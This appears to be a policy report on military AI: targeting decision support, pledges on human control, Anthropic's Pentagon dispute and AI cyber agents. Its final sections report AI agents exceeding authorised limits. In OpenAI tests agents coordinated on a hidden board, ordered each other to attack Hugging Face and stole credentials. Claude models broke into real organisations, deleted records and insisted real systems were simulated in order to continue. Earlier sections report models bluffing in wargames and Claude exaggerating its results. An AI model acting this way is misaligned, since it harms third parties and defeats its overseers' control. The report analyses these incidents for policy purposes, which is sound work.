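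The true number of legal errors could be higher. The army reportedly checked whether people in its sample were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and ministries. A ministry clerk could be correctly listed as affiliated and still be a legally protected civilian. But 37,000 is the number of people marked, not the number attacked, so these figures don't yield a count of wrongful deaths.

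Fifty officers spending an hour on each name could have seriously reviewed the whole list in about 93 eight-hour days. Time was short largely because of the rate at which commanders wanted to strike, though an army at war may not want to wait three months, especially when its targets move.

The same calculation is weaker evidence of rushed review in the Iran war. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one every four minutes. Neither figure measures review time, because several teams work in parallel and planners normally prepare many of the first day's targets long before a war. Preparing targets early is also risky, as Minab showed, because a target carefully approved years earlier can be out of date by the day of the attack.

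### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias could explain why 20 seconds felt like enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

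People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. How far people deferred also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser sounded.

A short training course might therefore move an officer from suspicion to overconfidence instead of solving the problem. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public who faced no consequences for wrong answers. Trained analysts might do better, or they might do worse because their commanders want targets and they may have to explain themselves if they overrule the software.

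### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested what language models do when they plan on their own. Eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The study covered five models and three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and several built up arms even from the calm start. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual safety training.

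*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, and the models played the same game in their place. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, and they could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. Telling the models to imagine players with extreme characters, such as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for groups of people who disagree.

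Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because companies have since replaced the models they used several times. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a newer study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis over 21 games and 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing. The models also bluffed, signalling one action and then taking another. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

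More capable models were not more peaceful, at least in this game. The 95% figure is not a forecast. The models had the powers of a head of state, which no government has given to software, and several nuclear powers have pledged to keep people in charge of launch decisions. The models also had no advisers or voters, and may have treated the exercise as fiction, where escalation makes a better story. Twenty-one games are also too few to say much about any one pair of models.

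Fielded systems do a different job from the models in public wargames. Maven ranks radar stations in a campaign that a government has already decided to fight, and no public wargame tests whether it puts a school on the list. The Pentagon also adapts commercial models with its own data, as Stanley told Defense One, so results from the public versions may not carry over. The finding about deadlines is probably the most relevant to real planning, because it suggests that how an officer describes the situation can greatly change the advice. An army could test this on its own systems by asking for the same plan with and without a deadline.

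### Whether a norm should cover decision support

Decision support falls outside the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways states could deal with that but do not choose between them.

States could add decision support systems (DSS) to the Geneva talks. Diplomats there have spent a decade discussing how people supervise machines, and much of what they learned would apply. But they have avoided singling out AI as a technology, while most worries about DSS concern AI and the data behind it. DSS also do far more than targeting, so diplomats would either address a small part of the subject or take on too much to cover well.

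A separate process would avoid this but would require new meetings and new experts. It could also produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons, because a system like Patriot could fall under either set depending on its mode. The third option is to rely on broader discussions of military AI, which are flexible but tend to produce general statements. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three and that the choice will depend on political will.

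Another suggestion is to look at what a decision-support system (DSS) connects to. In some experimental programmes, a DSS can point a weapon at a target automatically, so the human user only has to fire. A DSS that prints a list for a meeting next week leaves more chances to catch a mistake. A norm could cover only systems of the first kind, which would keep it narrow enough to negotiate. However, it would miss Lavender if officers copied names from one system to another by hand.

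Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes a much broader restriction. Like the campaign Stop Killer Robots, it calls for an immediate moratorium on the use of any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states could guarantee, among other things, that systems don't rely on data gathered in breach of human rights, that people can trace and explain the output, and that the pace of work stays within what users can mentally handle.

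The moratorium's scope depends on the meaning of "basis". If it means the only basis, the United States can say that it already complies, since its officers also consult other intelligence. If it means any part of the basis, the moratorium would forbid software that finds trucks in drone footage, and perhaps software that finds civilians near them. The conditions about speed and traceability are more useful than the main demand because they describe how a system should work, and an army could meet them one at a time.

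Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, but Human Rights Watch also makes a good argument that an army cannot adopt a method of attack that leaves no time for checks and then plead lack of time. This would rule out the usual excuse for a 20-second review while still allowing for real emergencies, such as a missile already in flight.

### The case for leaving it to existing law

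Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that American commanders distinguish between AI that supports the decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls them. On this view, a human commander remains bound by distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever software he uses. A commander who approves a strike without doing everything feasible to verify the target has already broken the law, so a new rule would add nothing.

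Minab gives this argument some support. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack there. The mission applied existing law to an attack that AI had helped to prepare. But its findings are not binding, and they came after the children had been killed. Existing law provides a good basis for describing what went wrong, but much less guidance for a staff deciding beforehand how much checking is enough.

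Supporters also say that better analysis spares civilians. Breaking Defense quotes Stanley as saying that people and machines both make mistakes and can catch each other's. He has an obvious interest in saying this and gave no figures, but the idea is reasonable. According to Bloomberg's source, Palantir built tools after Minab that review old intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. A program that compared the targeting database with recent satellite pictures could have detected the playground. The strongest practical objection to a moratorium on all AI in targeting is that it might stop an army from using such a program.

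An army's commanders decide whether to use the saved time for checking. Bloomberg's sources say that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff before the war. GovCIO Media & Research's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes Cooper's boast that his forces could find and engage targets at "the speed of thought". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become routine across an armed force, not just in targeting, people may give up careful consideration for speed without noticing.

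### Whether "a human decides" is a usable line

The legal test of whether a human decides is easy to apply, but it is also easy to pass. It distinguishes Patriot's manual mode from its auto-fire mode, but not an officer who studies a target for a day from one who glances at a name for 20 seconds. Blanchard and Bruun describe a decision support system whose user passively approves its output as a de facto autonomous weapon system. Under this test, a state could avoid a ban on autonomous weapons by having a person press a button to approve the system's output.

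An officer can satisfy a minimum review time by opening a file and waiting. A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a day is a little better, because commanders would have to assign more staff in order to strike faster, but it would not set a standard for the quality of the review.

An army could instead compare how often reviewers reject recommendations with how often the software is wrong. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and tests show that about 100 are mistakes. If the reviewers reject only 10, they have missed at least 90 or so mistakes, however long they took. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting pictures of fake weapons. A targeting staff could insert known schools and clinics into its lists during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch.

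These measures would give the phrase "a human decides" some meaning. Approval logs are among an army's most secret records, so rivals couldn't check the measures, just as they couldn't check a shutdown timer inside a drone. But an army could show the results to its own parliament or to close allies.

Even a diligent reviewer can miss an error if he checks the software against the same database it used. An officer who spent an hour on the Minab entry but looked only at that database would still have found the site listed as a Guard facility. To catch the error, he would have needed a recent picture or the analyst's note from 2019.

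## Political pledges, nuclear decisions and company terms, 2023 to 2026

Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium that would stop armies from basing targeting decisions on AI. Since 2023, dozens of governments have signed texts that cover many more uses of AI, including military payroll software, but these texts require very little of the signatories.

### Pledges that cover everything

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The declaration covers weapons, decision support, intelligence analysis, recruitment and payroll. Endorsing states declare that, among other measures, they "should" train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias, and build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended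 ways. Such safeguards are a sensible response to the risk that a system's effects go beyond what was authorised.

The Declaration sets no standard for the training or the safeguards, and nobody inspects them. An army could claim to comply even if its officers approved targets after 20 seconds, as long as they had first taken a course on automation bias.

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in the same week as the launch. South Korea hosted the second in 2024 and Spain the third in 2026, and each summit produced a non-binding text. The United Nations General Assembly took up the subject in December 2024 with resolution 79/239. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) explains that, in this resolution, the Assembly told the secretary-general to collect states' views on military AI other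 than lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted a successor, resolution 80/58, a year later.

| Instrument | Capability covered | Operative verb | Endorsers | United States, China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI, from weapons to payroll | States "should" take measures | 58 by late 2024 | US yes; China and Russia no |
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | AI in the military domain | "Invite" states to write national policies | About 60 | US and China yes; Russia not invited |
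| Seoul summit, September 2024 | The same, with a clause on nuclear weapons | States "should" follow principles | About 60 | US yes; China no; Russia not invited |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | AI in warfare, including oversight of AI-enabled weapons | Sets out 20 non-binding points | 35 of 85 states attending | US and China no; no report that Russia signed |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Military AI; the request for views leaves out lethal autonomous weapons | "Requests" a report | About 160 votes in favour | US for; Russia against; China did not oppose |
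| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Military AI | "Decides" to hold informal talks | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | US and Russia against; China neither opposed nor abstained |

The strongest verb in the table is "decides", in Resolution 80/58, and it commits the UN only to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The resolution does not require any state to change what its military does.

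The United States still voted against it, although it had supported the 2024 resolution and endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul. The text's requirements can hardly explain the vote. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration probably helps explain a similar American reversal on a resolution about autonomous weapons.

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible use but fearing they would fall behind rivals, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The declaration dealt with human oversight, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, which a competent army would want anyway, so this fear seems a weaker explanation for rejecting it than for refusing to give up a useful weapon. Delegates also told reporters that uncertainty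 about transatlantic alliances made states reluctant. Some governments may also have feared that a voluntary principle signed now would later become a legal duty.

Many states have not yet decided what they think about military AI. When the secretary-general asked for views under resolution 79/239, 31 member states replied, compared with 73 states in a similar exercise on lethal autonomous weapons in 2024. Many of those that replied wanted rules based on how armies use AI rather than on the technology itself. A broad text can give undecided governments a reason to form a policy, and endorsers of the American Declaration set up working groups in 2024 to compare how they test and oversee their systems. This work is useful, but a state can do all of it without refraining from any military use of AI.

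### One sentence about nuclear weapons

The first version of the American Declaration contained a strict clause calling on states to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version left this out, and dozens of states that have no nuclear weapons went on to endorse the Declaration.

The wording came from a paper that the United States, Britain and France had submitted in July 2022 to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments presented it as long-standing policy and promised to maintain it. The clause reappeared in the 2024 Seoul summit's text, which China didn't endorse.

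China accepted a shorter version on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Russia has not joined either statement.

In June 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. Later that year the General Assembly voted on a wider text about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications systems. More than a hundred states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The United States was by then opposing most new UN texts on military AI, so its vote doesn't mean it had abandoned human control over launches. But the vote does show that nuclear powers found a text covering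 the whole command system harder to accept than a sentence about one decision.

### What "human control" reaches

A nuclear launch is the last of many steps. Satellites and radars detect something, software checks whether it looks like a missile, and officers judge whether the warning is real. Advisers then brief the leader and set out options. If the leader orders a launch, others must authenticate, relay and carry out the order.

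The Lima statement covers the leader's decision, but it is doubtful that it covers any earlier step. A case from 1983 shows why this matters. On 26 September, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would use far more than five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

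Suppose a program had done Petrov's job and sent the Soviet leader a warning of five missiles at 98% confidence, with ten minutes to respond. This arrangement would satisfy the Lima wording because the leader would still have made the decision, but it would have removed the one person who doubted the satellites.

The 2022 wording probably covers this case, because a missile warning helps "inform" the decision. It should also cover a language model that drafts the leader's options, since a draft that omitted the option of waiting for more evidence could affect the choice as much as a false alarm. But the promise is only to keep "human control and involvement", and an officer who watches the software's output and forwards it is involved. Each government also judges for itself which actions are "critical".

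Neither wording forbids AI in early warning, and there are decent reasons to allow it. Software that combines reports from several kinds of sensor might have shown that no radar confirmed Petrov's missiles. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The officer checking the software would need some information that the software had not already processed. Otherwise, the officer would be in the same position as a reviewer at Minab who looked only at the old database.

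The pledges also cover little of what happens outside this chain. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean, could navigate by itself for days after a person had launched it. A cyber agent that blinded an early-warning radar wouldn't be using a nuclear weapon, but it might frighten the other side into using one.

### Why nuclear launch drew agreement

Leaders gave up almost nothing by keeping the nuclear launch decision away from software, because the decision stayed with them, and few presidents want to share it. An army that gave up automatic target recognition, by contrast, would lose speed and need more staff.

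The pledge is also unusually narrow. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no company sells a civilian product that decides on nuclear launches, so the pledge doesn't interfere with an industry. Its wording is easy to understand. It meets most of the conditions for restraint that Scharre and Lamberth set out, but not verification, because rivals can't inspect the software in a command bunker. However, a government has less reason to cheat on this promise than on most, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war would destroy its own country too.

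A state that fears a first strike on its leaders may want an automated system that can retaliate after they are dead. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, in the 1980s, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider an automated response system, because faster missiles were leaving a president too little time to decide. The pledge isn't completely empty, then, since it rules out one answer to a real military problem. But it is a weak precedent for autonomous targeting or model-assisted planning, where restraint would require armies to give up something they use every day.

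### Anthropic's two limits

Companies that supply AI can also restrict its use, without needing a consensus of 128 states. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and was the first company to put an advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the later court opinion, which describes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

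These narrow limits don't stop a staff from using Claude to rank targets that an officer then approves, as reportedly happened in Iran. The second limit protects only Americans, so it is more a civil liberties rule than a restraint on war. The first is closest to a norm on autonomous weapons, but other accounts of the dispute describe it as a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. Such a ban would probably allow a drone to finish an attack on a target its pilot chose.

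In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

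Amodei's main argument against fully autonomous weapons was that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought full autonomy might one day be necessary for defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. Terms that permit "any lawful use" therefore do not protect against such surveillance where the law is out of date.

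The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either, and that elected governments, not contractors, should decide how to use lawful tools. Officials also feared that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of a mission. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the government cited. Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that an operation the department might carry out was against its terms.

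That fear is reasonable for a model already in use during a battle, but it is a weaker reason to reject limits agreed in advance. A commander who knows before planning an operation that Claude will not control his drones can use something else. The refusal at one agency is more worrying for the Pentagon than the two contractual limits, because a user may not be able to predict such a refusal.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

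OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks at the end of February, as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had accepted them. The contract nevertheless permits use for all lawful purposes. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

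The limit in OpenAI's published clause covers only what another rule already restricts. The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, which doesn't ban any weapon. If the directive permits a particular autonomous weapon, the clause doesn't clearly forbid OpenAI's models from directing it.

OpenAI offered two answers to this. The contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so in OpenAI's view a looser directive wouldn't loosen the contract. That matters now that President Trump has ordered an update to the directive. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers instead of installing them on weapons, and kept control over their built-in safeguards. Keeping the models in the cloud rules out some weapons in practice, because a drone that loses its link can't use a model in a distant data centre. But a model in the data centre could still pick targets and send them to drones while the link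 holds.

In March, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause still depended on existing rules. Anthropic's version would have restricted something that American law allows, and the Pentagon would not accept that restriction.

### Two courts and two statutes

The government used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ. The first concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that law, finding that a company enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that description.

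The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under this law. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. They saw "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought its motive made no difference. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as also requiring malice.

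The majority asked whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable and didn't decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. It resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government, and Anthropic can keep its terms.

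The court's reasoning creates a problem for anyone who wants suppliers to enforce restraint. A promise in a contract works only if the customer keeps it, and on a classified network the supplier may never find out if the customer breaks it. Training the model to refuse avoids this dependence on the customer, but the court counted such training as manipulation, so a company that makes its limits effective gives the Pentagon a stronger reason to exclude it.

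On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he denied Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Supporters of the request include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians. A Trump-aligned think tank opposes it, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

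The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

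Even if Anthropic won, its limits would cover only its own products. The Pentagon has already turned to OpenAI and xAI, and an army can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission or knowledge. Company terms can temporarily keep a capability from militaries when only one or two firms can supply it.

### The US–China dialogue

A limit that both the United States and China accepted would cover far more. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely apart from the name of the technology. Neither quoted passage mentions weapons or military use.

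The governments have not published a list of incidents that would justify a message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, proposed a threshold of serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more warnings, many about break-ins that cause no damage. Chan's would be easier to agree on, but the warning might come only after the harm had occurred.

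Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might not know about an incident it should report to Beijing. A government is unlikely to use the channel to admit to an attack it ordered, so the channel is better suited to dealing with effects that go beyond what was authorised than to restraint in general.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should also let the two sides compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The governments had planned another round for that month, but it is unclear whether they held it separately from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

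After that meeting, Bessent described what sounds like a much wider version of the Lima statement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he states the agreement in three ways within a few sentences: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

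These three rules would prohibit different things. A Phalanx gun that fires at a missile without an order would break only the first, and only if its software counts as AI. If a president ordered a month-long air campaign in which drones chose every target, the campaign would satisfy the third rule because a human was involved when it began. It would break the first and perhaps the second, depending on whether each strike counts as a major action. All three rules use the word "involved" or leave the human's role undefined, so a 20-second approval might satisfy them.

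VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. In the Chinese account, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

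Bessent was travelling with Trump and may be reporting the conversation accurately. But so far the Shenzhen agreement is known only from one side's recollection, whereas the Lima statement gave both governments the same wording to cite. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that the two sides need to define which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under wartime pressure could otherwise come to rely on the machine's recommendation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

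## AI agents in cyber operations, 2025 and 2026

A cyber operation could easily include the human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, even if an officer approved only one goal and nobody reviewed the thousands of actions an AI agent then took towards it.

A cyber agent is usually a language model connected to ordinary computing tools. It receives a goal, issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on time or cost. Unlike NotPetya, which followed fixed instructions, an agent that finds one route blocked tries another, so the person who launches it can't list its actions in advance.

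Suppose an officer authorises an AI agent to copy one foreign ministry's email within 48 hours. The ministry's server is well protected, but the company that maintains it is not, so the agent breaks into the company first. The company also maintains a hospital's computers, and the intrusion crashes them. The officer limited the target and time but never considered how the agent would get in. Human hackers would probably have asked the officer before breaking into the company.

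In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, Kott (2018) expected autonomous agents to become the main cyber fighters on future battlefields, but thought the AI of the time was not advanced enough. By 2026, AI agents could carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

### Measured capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

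A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in power stations and waterworks.

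These networks were easy targets because they were small and had no defenders, the model started with access, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The results show that an agent can take over a small, badly protected network, but not that it could do the same to a well-run power company. However, the models were still improving when they reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more money might get further.

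AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, a task length of one hour would grow to almost three hours at the earlier rate and almost six at the later one.

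Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI can't tell by how much because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models complete nearly all of them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, which puts the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. The two estimates agree fairly well, though they use similar methods and could share the same errors.

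These abilities also spread quickly. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A norm that relied on a few companies to control access would have only months to work before open-weight models caught up.

### Use by states

States have mostly used language models to assist human hackers. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups using them to research targets, write deceptive emails and develop malware. In July 2025 Ukraine's emergency response team found malware that queried a language model for its next commands once inside a network. The team linked the malware to a Russian state-backed group. The article nonetheless describes military use of AI for offensive cyber operations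 as being at an early stage.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a more automated campaign that it had detected in September. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had got into a few of them. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

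Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the technical traces that other defenders would need to check it, so the attribution to China depends largely on the company's word. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had greatly overstated how fast the agent worked. It never explained what the 80 to 90% was a percentage of. If it was a percentage of commands, the figure is less striking, because hackers have long used simple programs that send thousands of commands automatically. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

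Even so, the campaign is probably the best public evidence that a state will hand most of an intrusion to an AI agent. It isn't evidence that an agent will cause effects its operators didn't authorise, since the spies seem to have got what they asked for. A rule that required only human involvement wouldn't have stopped the campaign, because people made the main decisions. The UN norms barely restrict it, because they mostly don't cover espionage.

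American agencies use these models too. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) summarises news reports that the National Security Agency and others kept using Mythos for cybersecurity tasks despite the Pentagon's warnings about Anthropic. Those tasks could involve defending American networks, attacking foreign ones, or both.

### The Hugging Face breach

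The best evidence on agents that exceed their limits comes from companies' tests. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had set up a shared message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

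OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, because most of them already had the answer they needed and the extra check they were trying to get past didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

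OpenAI had authorised attacks only on the test software. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds. One paused for that reason, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents held back when one of them asked the group to wait. The agents were giving and following orders among themselves without human approval.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One of its teams had noticed a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the board's significance. They rebuilt the affected system, and agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July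 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported the breach. By then agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but the tests ran with weaker safeguards, and an army might run its agents that way too.

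METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but accepted free use of its models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. At ten seconds per message, a person would have needed about 194 hours to read everything, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation produced those messages in five days, so a duty officer could not have reviewed them all as they appeared.

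### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident, from January. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In each run, a single agent worked for between about 10 and 34 hours.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
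- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

The research model may have stopped the attack only by chance. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test, it usually continued.

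None of the prompts listed the systems that the agents were allowed to attack. Anthropic had relied on isolation from the internet to set the limits, so the agents had no clear instructions to follow when the isolation failed. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Mythos 5, however, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that they were real. A well-written authorisation therefore helps, but an agent may still interpret the facts in whatever way lets it continue.

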